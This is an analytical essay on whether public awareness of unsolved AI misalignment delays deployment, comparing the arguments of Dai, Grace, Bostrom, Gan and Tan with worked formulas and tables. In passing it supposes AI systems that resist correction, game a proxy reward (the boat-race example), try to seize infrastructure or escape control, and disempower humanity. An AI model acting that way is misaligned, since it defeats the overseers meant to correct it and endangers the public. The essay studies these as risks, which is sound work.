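# How public awareness of a known but unsolved AI risk affects when AI is deployed

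## The question and two opposing answers

A known unsolved hazard is a danger that informed people accept as real but that has no adequate fix yet. Artificial intelligence has several, and the most debated is misalignment. An AI system may pursue aims that its makers did not intend, and a capable enough system may resist correction. People at the top of the industry know about this risk. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, joined its board and its safety committee. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he shares the fear that AI will enter a rapid cycle of self-improvement, and he warned about building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "without more robust alignment".

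It is unclear how knowing about an unsolved risk affects when developers release AI. A developer that believes its product has a dangerous, unfixed flaw might wait for the fix, delay briefly, or release on schedule. The question is hardest when no law or treaty forces it to wait. Two writers on AI risk have given opposing answers. Wei Dai thinks company and government leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see an open problem in it. Katja Grace thinks people can know a system might end humanity and still have strong private reasons to use it.

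### Hazards, knowers and dates

Nobody can wait for a fix to a danger they don't know about, though a generally cautious developer may go slowly for other reasons and avoid some harm by luck. If a danger has an available but expensive fix, the developer can budget for it. For example, a company can plan for a filter that costs two million dollars and takes three months to install, because it knows the price and when the wait will end. If the danger is known but unsolved, nobody can say what a fix will cost or whether it will come next year, in twenty years, or never.

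It is often unclear whether an AI problem counts as fixed, because developers can often patch individual symptoms without solving the underlying problem. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a system whose trainers wanted it to finish a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the route. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Engineers can generally fix such a fault in a weak system on a narrow task. These fixes don't solve the broader problem that a system optimising for an imperfect stand-in for what people want will often behave in ways they did not intend. That problem gets harder as systems find strategies their designers cannot anticipate. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it has fixed every failure it has seen and still face a known unsolved hazard.

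Recognition means the belief that a hazard is real and unfixed. The public can act on that belief by voting or refusing to buy a product, developers can hold the product back, and governments can legislate or, as large customers, decline to buy it. These groups may recognise a hazard at different times and to different degrees, so a poll that finds widespread worry is weak evidence of what a company's directors believe.

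It also matters which step is delayed. A developer can postpone training a system, using it internally, releasing it to selected customers or with some capabilities withheld (a restricted release), or releasing it to everyone. "Deployment" here means putting a system to use outside its development team, which excludes training and internal use. That omission is serious for some hazards because, as one reply to Dai points out, a world-ending event could begin during testing or even during training. A company that trains a dangerous model on schedule and then withholds it has delayed deployment but may have avoided little of the danger.

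Delay is the time between the date a developer would have deployed if the hazard had gone unrecognised and the date it actually deployed. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 June. Until the end of March it lacks the computer chips it needs to serve customers, and in April and May it runs safety tests that it would have skipped had it not known about the hazard. Recognition caused two months of delay, although the company released the model five months after finishing it. If a company announces a six-month pause on a model that would not have been ready for a year, the delay may well be zero. Delay could in principle even be negative, because people who hear that a technology is powerful enough to be dangerous also learn that it is powerful, which may draw in competitors and bring deployment forward.

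Delay imposed by law should be counted separately from delay caused by public awareness alone. A ban penalizes companies that deploy, and it also binds their rivals, so a company that waits has less reason to fear that someone else will profit from its restraint. Legal delay could also outlast the hazard that prompted it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that, if society pauses AI at all, there is a considerable chance of an indefinite de facto ban, and cites existing bans, including one concerning human genomes, that governments may never lift. Attributing all of that delay to awareness would hide the effect of awareness in the more common case where no ban follows.

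In an open letter in 2023, for example, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and other prominent people in technology called for a temporary pause on AI development. About seven months later, Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* reported that the pause had not happened and that President Biden had just issued an executive order on the safety and security of AI. The letter may have helped to bring about the order, but that would not show that it made any developer wait.

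Much of the optimism about public awareness depends on government action. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin claims that if eight billion people knew what many LessWrong users know, the leading companies could not develop what they want to, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not come for a while. LessWrong is an online forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, and AGI is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He may be right, but the steps he recommends include policies that change the incentives to race, so we can't tell from his forecast how long the companies would hold off if everyone knew and the policies never came.

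### Dai: leaders wait for the problems they can see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible when company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or hidden in a common blind spot. He grants that legibility is a spectrum but treats it as binary for simplicity. His central premise is that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow its deployment, while a legible problem remains open. If only illegible problems remain, he sees a high risk that they will go ahead.

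The consequences are easier to see with dates, which Dai himself does not use. Let R be the year in which a system is otherwise ready, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the years in which leaders come to regard each legible problem as solved. If leaders always wait, the deployment year is the latest of them:

T = max(R, S₁, S₂, …)

Suppose the system is ready in 2030. Problem A is legible, and researchers will solve it in 2032. Problem B is illegible and needs work until 2036. The company deploys in 2032, with B still unsolved. If extra effort solves A by 2030, the company deploys that year, and the people working on B have two fewer years before deployment. If somebody instead makes B legible, the company delays deployment by four years, to 2036.

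Dai therefore concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for anyone worried about human extinction, because it brings deployment forward, as work on making AI more capable does. By the same reasoning, he rates making an illegible problem highly legible as "almost as good as solving it".

Dai counts a problem as open if it *appears* unsolved on the information that leaders have. This wording weakens the premise, because a convincing demonstration that the problem has gone away would lead them to release the system just as a real fix would. The boat-race example suggests that a patch could easily produce such a demonstration.

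When readers asked for examples, Dai said the most legible problems were those that actually delay releases. His example for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was "wokeness" in its chatbot. For most companies, he gave the examples of a model that says it wants to cause human extinction, or one that helps with terrorism on demand, such as by assisting with a biological weapon. He was reluctant to list illegible problems because he thought most readers would not understand an example or would dismiss it. He later compiled a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which includes flaws in particular alignment proposals and dangers that arise from people interacting with AI.

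Others had expressed related views before. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before any failed in a way that could cause extinction. He thought people would learn from those failures instead of making superficial fixes and redeploying, though he was fairly confident that several people would disagree with him on this point. According to the interviewers' summary, *Rohin Shah*, he put the chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention at 90%, largely because he expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to correct problems as they came up.

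Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, made a looser version of this point in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. He said that if the probability of an AI catastrophe is high, then at some point all of humanity is aligned in preventing it, which gives the risk a "self-modulating aspect". PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) took him to concede that the underlying risk is high, but the transcript is unclear on whether he did. His claim is mainly about effort. More people working on a danger may shorten the time to a fix, but his claim doesn't commit anyone to holding a product back until then.

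### Grace: knowing the danger leaves the incentive in place

Three years before Dai's post, Katja Grace argued in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), a page for the research group AI Impacts, that knowing about the danger would not be enough to prevent deployment. She thinks even people who care unusually much about humanity's future could want to deploy a system that might wipe it out. Most of the harm from extinction would fall on others, so a person who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is good for society. If that person also expects somebody else to take the same risk anyway, holding back prevents less harm.

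Both considerations fit into one inequality, which reconstructs her argument and does not appear on her page. A person deploys if

B > p × q × C

Here B is what the person deciding would personally gain by deploying, and so would lose by cancelling. p is the risk that deployment leads to disaster, and q is the chance that the person's own restraint would change the outcome. C is how bad the disaster would be *for the person deciding*, in the same units as B. It includes what that person would sacrifice for other people, so a generous person has a large but finite C.

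In one of Grace's examples, someone must choose between deploying the largest AI model to date and trying to call off the project. They believe that models become an existential threat at some scale, and they give this one a 1% chance of being the dangerous one. They value humanity's future a lot, but not ten times more than their career. If C is set at its upper limit of ten careers and restraint would certainly avert the disaster (q = 1), the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1 × 10, or a tenth of a career. That is four years of a forty-year working life, so anyone who would lose more than that by cancelling will deploy. If q is only 0.2, because a competitor will probably release something similar, the figure falls to 0.02 of a career, or a little under ten months.

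Turned round, the inequality gives the level of risk at which this person stops, B ÷ (q × C):

| What cancelling costs | Risk at which the person stops, q = 1 | Risk at which the person stops, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a career | 1% | 5% |
| Half a career | 5% | 25% |
| A whole career | 10% | 50% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the last row is uncomfortable. Someone who values humanity's survival at ten times their own career, and who expects rivals to go ahead in four cases out of five, would give up that career only if they believed there was at least a 50% chance of disaster. At q = 0.1, they would go ahead unless they were certain of disaster.

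Grace's other example is an everyday choice. A client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that the AI lawyer has poor motives and that handing resources to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, which the client cares about. But a single case contributes very little to this. If it added one in a million to the chance of disaster, the human lawyer would be the better choice only if the client valued avoiding the disaster at more than $9.9 billion. Even if all such clients recognized the risk, every one of them might still pick the AI.

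Grace argues that such situations would be common. In many scenarios the disaster arrives decades after the decisions that caused it. People tend to value benefits to future strangers much less than immediate benefits to themselves, and many say they do not intrinsically care whether humanity exists in the long run. A misaligned system can also be useful for years. For example, an AI that aggressively optimises for mining coal is good for the coal company until it has the resources to mine destructively.

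None of this has been measured, so she concludes only that knowledge of the risk seems unlikely to remove the incentive reliably. Her argument depends heavily on the assumption that disaster is slow or uncertain enough for the person to enjoy the benefit first. Carlsmith also thinks that deploying a possibly misaligned system can be rational for an individual and bad for society, but he counts harm to the decision-makers and their loved ones among the factors in the decision. If the disaster would come within a year and kill the person choosing, C no longer depends on that person's generosity towards strangers.

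In terms of the inequality, Dai's premise amounts to the claim that p × q × C usually exceeds B for a problem leaders can see. Grace sees no reason to count on that. Neither says how long anyone would wait, because the inequality doesn't include time. It compares deploying with not deploying, but the realistic alternative is to deploy later, after more research has lowered p.

### The halt assumption under fire

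One reader of Dai's post called its premise "the halt assumption" and doubted it. The reader wrote that unsolved alignment problems plainly remain, yet the people in charge are not moving to halt AI development. The reader's example was Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had publicly called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI.

As evidence this is suggestive but limited. The episode embarrassed the company and killed nobody, and a military purchaser may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the flaw had little to do with the work it was buying. Another participant made the general form of this point: current releases just aren't that dangerous, so the readiness of companies to ship them says little about what they would do with a system they thought lethal. The critics then have to extrapolate, and so does Dai. (The record of AI products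 released with known flaws bears on this, but mostly for flaws well short of catastrophe.)

Several replies give reasons why the extrapolation might go badly. One predicts that competitive pressure would lead to deployment even if researchers had legibly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe, so the problem is leaders' tolerance for risk rather than their understanding of it. Another says that elites can already see the alignment problem but ignore it for the usual reasons of power, money and the arms race, because the only solution on offer, "don't build it yet", would mean giving up too much. In terms of the inequality, B is large.

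Another objection is that a conscientious developer might regard its own inaction as the greater danger. If a company believes that less careful rivals would take its place, it will expect its restraint to make disaster more likely, so q is in effect negative. The better the company thinks of itself, the stronger this reason to proceed becomes. This should worry people who hope that the most safety-minded developers will delay longest once they recognize the risk.

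Software industry habits also encourage early deployment. One commenter observes that since applications moved from physical discs to servers, companies have rushed releases, believing that users will find the bugs and an update will fix them. That belief is reasonable for most software, but applying it to a system that could resist correction assumes that the system won't resist.

Legibility may also be less stable than Dai's argument requires. Another commenter thinks that people with the right incentives can be "amazing at not noticing or understanding obvious understandable problems". If so, a company's leaders might see a problem clearly in January and no longer see it clearly by the launch in June, without any new evidence. Whether they recognize the problem would then depend partly on the planned release date, even though recognition was supposed to change that date.

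Dai responded to this criticism by narrowing the claim. He suggested replacing "legible safety problems" with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment", so that the claim becomes that solving *those* problems brings deployment forward. This is true, but nearly by definition, and it drops the more interesting prediction that legible problems are the ones that gate deployment. Whether a problem does so now has to be established case by case. A critic in the same thread gave an example of one that probably does not. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would be extremely unlikely to slow down because of a subpar model specification, the document that sets out how its models should behave. If that is right, improving the document makes the system safer without bringing deployment forward.

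The critic who named the halt assumption did leave a door open. It might *become* true, if leaders' threshold for concern changed.

### Would a board stop a project it believed lethal?

The best case for such a change comes from an explicitly unfinished argument that circulated among AI safety researchers in 2024. It contradicts the common picture of companies knowingly locked into a suicidal race that only governments can end. According to the argument, if every decision-maker at a leading AI company believed that the next step would almost certainly destroy humanity, they would leave the race whatever their competitors did.

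The argument starts from a hypothetical meeting of Alphabet's board. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, is preparing the training run that it expects to produce AGI, and OpenAI is about to start its own. An earlier model has already tried and failed to seize key infrastructure. DeepMind's engineers estimate a 50% chance that the next model will escape their control, and its threat analysts estimate a 50% chance that an escape would cause human extinction within five years. Going ahead therefore has a 50% chance of making Alphabet the most powerful company ever, a 25% chance of causing a large catastrophe that humanity survives, and a 25% chance of causing extinction. Dropping out of the race means putting every resource into alignment and control, and starting the run only once the company is confident of avoiding catastrophe, even if OpenAI builds AGI first.

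According to this argument, the directors would drop out because they would be gambling with their own lives. They might proceed if they did not mind AI replacing humanity, had an extreme appetite for risk, or deluded themselves that all would be well. On this view, all three are unlikely, though the last resembles the motivated blindness that Dai's critics regard as ordinary.

Grace's reasoning can accommodate much of this. Here p is 25% instead of 1%, the disaster happens within the directors' lifetimes, and C includes their deaths and those of their families. If we ignore the survivable catastrophe and let W be the value of winning to the directors, then with q = 1 they stop if 0.25 × C exceeds 0.5 × W. This means they stop if extinction is more than twice as bad for them as winning is good. Most people would surely say extinction is that bad.

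But OpenAI is about to start its own run. If that run is similarly dangerous and will happen regardless, the directors gain little safety by abstaining. At q = 0.2, extinction has to be more than ten times as bad as victory is good for the calculation to favour restraint, and as q approaches zero it stops favouring restraint. The directors might still refuse to be the ones who do it, or hope that their withdrawal would unsettle OpenAI. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the fact that they would die too. The argument also makes its claim about near-certain destruction but illustrates it with odds of one in four, and it would be most useful to know what a board would do at odds between those two.

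Pichai, who would be in the room, has treated q as important. In an interview after the 2023 letter, a journalist suggested that he could email his engineers telling them to take six months off. Pichai asked what that would achieve if others did not do the same, and said he saw no way to do it effectively without involving governments.

The argument also includes the caveat that a real board would probably have far worse information than the directors in the imagined meeting. Real directors would not know what other laboratories were doing. There would be no agreed signal for when training a model becomes dangerous, and it would take only one overconfident laboratory to miss that point. The directors might have to decide at short notice. The engineers' worst estimates might never reach them, so a board that would halt at 25% might never see that figure. *Stop AI now* raises the same doubt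 about the wider hope that people will see the risks clearly in time to stop, because progress has repeatedly surprised people in the field and the usual metrics do not measure the things that matter.

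## How long a single decision-maker would wait

Adding time to Grace's inequality is easiest if we first leave out competitors. Suppose one actor controls the only advanced AI system, knows it has a dangerous flaw that nobody can fix yet, and can release it at any time. How long should they wait? Competitors would normally shorten the wait, so the answer is probably closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

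### Waiting has to teach something

A decision-maker who delays releasing an AI system for a year can still release it afterward, but nobody can undo a release that has killed everyone. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open the option value of waiting. It depends on whether the decision-maker might learn something in the meantime that would change their decision.

If success is worth V, a disaster would mean a loss of 10V, and the actor puts the chance of a fatal flaw at 5%, releasing today is worth 0.95V − 0.05 × 10V = 0.45V. If a year of testing would show for certain whether the flaw is there, the actor could wait and release the system only if it is sound, which they expect with 95% probability. At a discount rate of 5% a year, waiting is worth about 0.90V today, twice as much as releasing at once. Even if the test misses the flaw half the time, waiting is worth about 0.67V.

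If the actor learns nothing during the year, they face the same 5% gamble twelve months later. The gamble is then worth 0.43V, so they would have done better to release at the start. The same is true of an actor who runs excellent tests but has already decided to launch whatever the results.

### A waiting-time formula

Testing shows how dangerous a system is, and research can also make it less dangerous. A small model of how research reduces the danger gives a specific waiting time, though its numbers are invented for illustration.

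Let p be the risk of disaster that the actor perceives today, and let λ be the safety learning rate, the speed at which further research lowers that risk. After τ years the risk is p·e^(−λτ). With λ = 0.5 it halves every 1.4 years, and with λ = 0.1 every seven. Success is worth V, disaster costs D, and r is the yearly rate at which a benefit loses value through delay. Waiting τ years and then deploying is worth

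e^(−rτ) × [V − p·e^(−λτ)·(V + D)]

The last bracket contains V + D because a disaster forfeits the success as well as doing the damage. To find the best date, write q for the risk that remains at some moment. A little more waiting pays as long as

λ·q·(V + D) > r·[V − q·(V + D)]

The left side is the yearly saving from lower risk, and the right side is the yearly cost of postponing whatever deployment is now worth. The best moment comes when the two are equal. Putting q = p·e^(−λτ) and solving for τ gives

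τ* = (1/λ) × ln[(r + λ)·p·(V + D) / (r·V)]

or zero if that is negative. If λ is zero the formula breaks down, and the actor either deploys at once or never does. The waits below assume D = 10V and r = 0.05.

| Safety learning rate | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | none | none | never deploy | never deploy |
| λ = 0.01 | none | none | 97 years | 189 years |
| λ = 0.1 | none | 5.0 years | 18.9 years | 28.0 years |
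| λ = 0.5 | 0.4 years | 3.6 years | 6.4 years | 8.2 years |
| λ = 2 | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |

Recognition affects the wait by changing p, the actor's estimate of the risk. If λ = 0.5, an actor whose estimate rises from 1% to 20% waits more than six years instead of five months. If λ = 0.1, they wait almost nineteen years instead of deploying immediately. If research achieves nothing, they never deploy, because a 20% risk is above the break-even level of V ÷ (V + D), which here is 1/11, or about 9%.

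When both waits are positive, subtracting one from the other cancels everything except the two perceived risks and the learning rate:

added delay = ln(new p ÷ old p) / λ

Doubling the perceived risk therefore adds one halving time of the risk to the wait, whether the doubling is from 5% to 10% or from 20% to 40%. The added delay doesn't depend on the size of the benefit or the severity of the disaster, though both still determine whether the actor waits at all. At λ = 0.1, the actor waits only when p is above 3%, so the rise from 1% to 3% adds no delay, and the full rise from 1% to 20% adds 18.9 years instead of 30.

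The formula also gives the risk at which an actor who waits will deploy, which is rV ÷ [(r + λ)(V + D)]. At λ = 0.5 this is 0.8%, whatever the actor believed the initial risk to be. An actor who believes the initial risk is 1% when it is really 20% also waits for 0.8%, but launches after five months, when the real risk is still 16.5%. In this model, recognizing the true risk can therefore prevent most of the danger while adding only about six years to the wait.

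In the 5% column, the wait rises from zero to five years and then falls as research gets faster (higher λ), because very slow research isn't worth waiting for and fast research finishes early. A hazard that nobody knows how to fix can therefore cause no delay or a delay of centuries, depending on whether the actor puts the risk below or above the break-even point of one in eleven. Estimates of p for advanced AI fall on both sides of that point.

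### Bostrom's risky operation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) replaces V and D with years of human life. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous heart operation on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient represents everyone now alive, and about 170,000 people die every day.

He assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, he assumes medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. He counts only existing people, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400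 years is roughly the 40 years people would have without it. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then lets the actor wait while research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year and people go on dying at a rate of one in forty. These are the delays that maximise expected years of life:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
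| 0% | none | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | none | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | none | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years in the 95% column of the second row. A reader who recoded the model noticed the slip, and Bostrom's own formula gives 31.4.)

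These waits are much shorter than the invented ones above, although the mathematics is almost identical. Bostrom's formula is the earlier one with r set to the death rate of 2.5% and D set to only 3% of V, because a failed launch loses 40 years and a successful one gains 1,360. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, his best wait is eight months. If disaster is instead ten times as bad as success is good, and everything else stays the same, the best wait is 23 years. Two people who agree on the initial risk and how fast research will reduce it can therefore differ by two decades on when to launch, because they disagree about how bad disaster would be.

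The actor in this model also launches at a risk most people would find shockingly high. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, an actor who waits at all should launch once the chance of extinction has fallen to about 19%.

Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on his numbers, and his variations show that the best waiting time is very sensitive to other assumptions when the risk falls slowly. With a 50% initial risk falling by 1% a year, the best plan is to launch immediately. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best plan is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. If people are moderately averse to gambling with their remaining years as well, the best wait is 4.4 years. When research halves the risk every year, the same changes only move the wait between 3.2 and 3.9 years.

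Impatience lengthens the wait in Bostrom's model because most of the gain from a successful launch lies centuries away, so discounting shrinks it far more than it shrinks the decades people stand to lose. Discounting at 3% a year raises D from 3% of V to about 126% of V. The effect reverses if life after a successful launch is much better from the first day, because an impatient person then wants that day to come sooner.

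### Racing to the system, then pausing

So far the actor has had a finished but undeployed system. In Bostrom's more elaborate version, AGI does not exist yet, and safety research speeds up once it does because researchers can study the actual system and use it as an assistant. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until it arrives. The yearly rate then rises to 70% for about four months, drops to 25% for the following year, and falls again after that.

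With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives is nine months, and with 50% it is 1.3 years. An actor who could also speed up the first phase, before AGI arrives, should do so and then pause, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a 20% initial risk, the best launch date would then come 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

On this account, recognizing the risk should delay deployment and may speed up training. This is worrying for anyone who agrees with Dai's critic that a catastrophe could begin during testing. In Bostrom's main model, the AI can destroy humanity only at launch, so studying it beforehand carries no such risk. He also considers a world that becomes more dangerous once near-AGI systems appear. Doubling the death rate from that point cuts the nine-month pause to under four months.

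He also adds tests, which bring back the option value of waiting. The actor no longer knows how dangerous the system is and at first treats seven levels of risk between 1% and 99% as equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the actor runs a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In the five-year scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Because the pause depends on what the actor finds, it averages about a year for the safest kind of system and five and a half years for the most dangerous.

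In four of Bostrom's eight scenarios, however, the tests shorten the average pause, because good results let the actor stop waiting sooner. Better evidence about a hazard can therefore lead to earlier deployment even when the hazard is real. All of this assumes that decision-makers will act on the results, which Bostrom calls crucial.

### Whose lives, and how many

The discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong was mostly about its ethics. One critic compared indifference to future people with the outlook of a sociopath who kills whoever is in the way, and argued that earlier generations who reasoned like this would have risked everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably gone extinct. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, though he does not endorse it as the whole truth, and that its implications are worth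 working out separately.

Another reader calculated how much the assumption affects the wait. If people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. The life expectancy of those now alive would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. The same sacrifice adds at least four years to every launch time in Bostrom's table.

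This seems the most damaging objection, because it does not dispute his medical assumptions and requires so little altruism. It is less clear that real decision-makers have even that much. A defender of the paper cited falling birth rates and how little people save for the distant future to argue that most people care mainly about their living relatives. The critic replied that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Both are probably right, and a willingness to make a 10% sacrifice is compatible with both claims.

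Other readers thought Bostrom had miscounted the interests of the living. People want their children to grow up, and many want the world to continue after them, which a sum of life-years leaves out. One reader doubted that everyone would get the longer life. If only the 3,000 or so billionaires did, average life expectancy would hardly change. Another thought that a botched launch might leave people in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, which could be worse than death. Each of these objections makes V smaller or D larger, and so lengthens the wait.

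Another objection was that treatments for ageing might arrive without superintelligence, and people who expect to live for centuries anyway could wait longer for it. Bostrom accepts this. In one scenario where AGI is already available and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fall to those of a healthy 20-year-old before launch. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

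Bostrom is working out what would be good for the population, not predicting what a company would do. But his assumptions weaken the argument that directors would abandon a lethal project because they would be risking their own lives. Directors who expect superintelligence to give them another 1,360 years have a selfish reason to accept that risk. At the 25% risk of extinction in the imagined Alphabet meeting, such a director would wait under three years if research cut the risk by 10% a year, and not at all if the cut were 1% a year. Bostrom notes that the old and the ill should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, so a board's average age might affect its decision.

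A lone actor might instead wait forever. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who decides "not today" every day. If research goes as expected, a year's progress shortens the model's three-year wait to two, so the launch date stays the same. But if researchers keep discovering new failures as fast as they fix the old ones, perceived risk doesn't fall and the launch date moves back by a year every year.

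### Pausing without knowing how fast safety improves

For a known unsolved hazard, λ may well be the least certain number in the waiting formula. In the invented example, an actor who believes λ is 0.5 and sees a 20% risk plans to deploy in 6.4 years. If λ is really 0.1, the risk on that date is still 10.6%, which is above the break-even level, so never deploying would be better than deploying then.

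In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies pacing, which means letting AI capabilities grow only as fast as safety advances. In his model, a laboratory divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator wants to promise that the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet, will never exceed a ceiling, and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late. The deadline stands in for a rival, which the model does not include.

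In Gan's model, some of the danger comes from running an AI system of a given strength month after month, and the rest comes from each step to a stronger one. Slowing down increases the first danger, because the laboratory runs each system for longer, and leaves the second unchanged. Delay therefore helps only through the safety knowledge the laboratory builds in the meantime, which is a stricter version of the point about option value.

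Gan's numerical scenario covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he treats them as judgments, not estimates. Operating the final model without any safety knowledge would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the hazard almost six times.

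One halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity he fits to the group's judgments, even if every chip is used for safety research. Giving safety research twenty times its usual share of computing power speeds up learning less than threefold. The laboratory needs at least 17.2 months of learning and has 30, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, the laboratory needs more than 30 months and cannot keep both promises under any rule.

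Gan also shows how to keep them when research is somewhat better than that. The laboratory first spends a year using all its computing power on safety while capabilities stand still, then follows its original development path exactly a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research then needs an eighth of the total instead of half, which leaves the rest for building protection.

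Waiting 30 months works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At 0.69 times, the remaining chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get no service during the wait, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If the regulator can be confident that research is as productive as the fitted value, seven and a half months of learning is enough and the loss is 4.1%.

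Gan puts the pause at the start, while Bostrom puts it near the end. An early pause adds little risk because the first model is weak. In Gan's calibration, waiting a year at the start adds 0.018 to the total hazard, and the knowledge gained cuts the rest from 1.39 to 0.49, even with safety research at its usual small share. In a late pause, research on stronger models may be more productive, and its results have less time to become outdated. But a late pause leaves the earlier months unprotected and cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling. At full speed, the breach comes in month 13, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

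The disagreement is largely about whether lessons from weak systems still protect people from strong ones. In Gan's main scenario, they do so fully. If early research is less productive or its results lose value, the case for learning first requires a more optimistic bound on productivity. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn much more once they have the real system, because until then they do not know which algorithms and architectures it will use.

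The usefulness of early public recognition depends partly on how well early lessons carry over to later systems, which nobody has measured. If they carry over well, people who recognise the hazard years in advance can protect against it with little sacrifice. If they don't, an early pause may teach researchers little, and Bostrom fears that people would then conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when a pause would help.

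## Races in which a disaster would strike every competitor

A developer with no competitor loses only time by waiting, but one with a rival may also lose the race. Waiting may not add any safety either, because a disaster caused by the rival would kill the cautious developer too. One argument is that recognising how bad such a disaster would be produces no delay at all. In several other models with similar assumptions, a large enough danger can stop a race. The main disagreement is over whether the rival will deploy regardless of what the other developer does.

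### When the disaster cancels out

The finance scholar Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two players developing AGI. The first to deploy ends the race. Let V be the value of the system, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of its value that goes to the player who comes second. The system is safe with probability π. If it is not, each player suffers a loss of D. The player who deploys first, the leader, can expect

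L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

The first term is the leader's share of a successful launch, the second is the expected loss from a disaster, and the third is the cost, which the leader pays either way. The other player, the follower, can expect

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower avoids the cost of deploying and receives only the second-place share. But a disaster would be global, so the follower has the same expected loss from it as the leader.

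A player who thinks the rival is about to deploy will try to get there first if L is greater than F. Both sides of that comparison contain (1 − π)D, so it cancels, and what remains is

V > I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

This is the preemption threshold, the value at which it pays to deploy before the rival does. It doesn't contain D. A player with no rival would instead ask whether L is greater than zero, which gives the survival threshold:

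V > [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π]

Suppose deployment costs 1, the winner takes everything (S = 0), and the system has an even chance of being safe.

| Loss in a disaster (D) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | 100 |

Tan calls the gap the "suicide region". If the system is worth 5 and D is 10, deploying has an expected payoff of −3.5, which is terrible, but letting the rival deploy has one of −5. If D is 100, the payoffs are −48.5 and −50. Going first is better by 1.5 in both cases. (The gap here is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. Tan's third proposition subtracts them the other way round and so has the wrong sign, but he is right that the gap widens as D grows.)

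These thresholds give the value at which a developer would deploy, not the date, and Tan leaves the best time to deploy for later work. As a rough estimate, if the system's value doubled every year and everything else stayed the same, a developer without a rival would deploy 2.6 years later than a racing one when D is 10, and 5.7 years later when D is 100. Learning that a disaster would be ten times worse would therefore delay the lone developer by about three years but would not delay the racing one.

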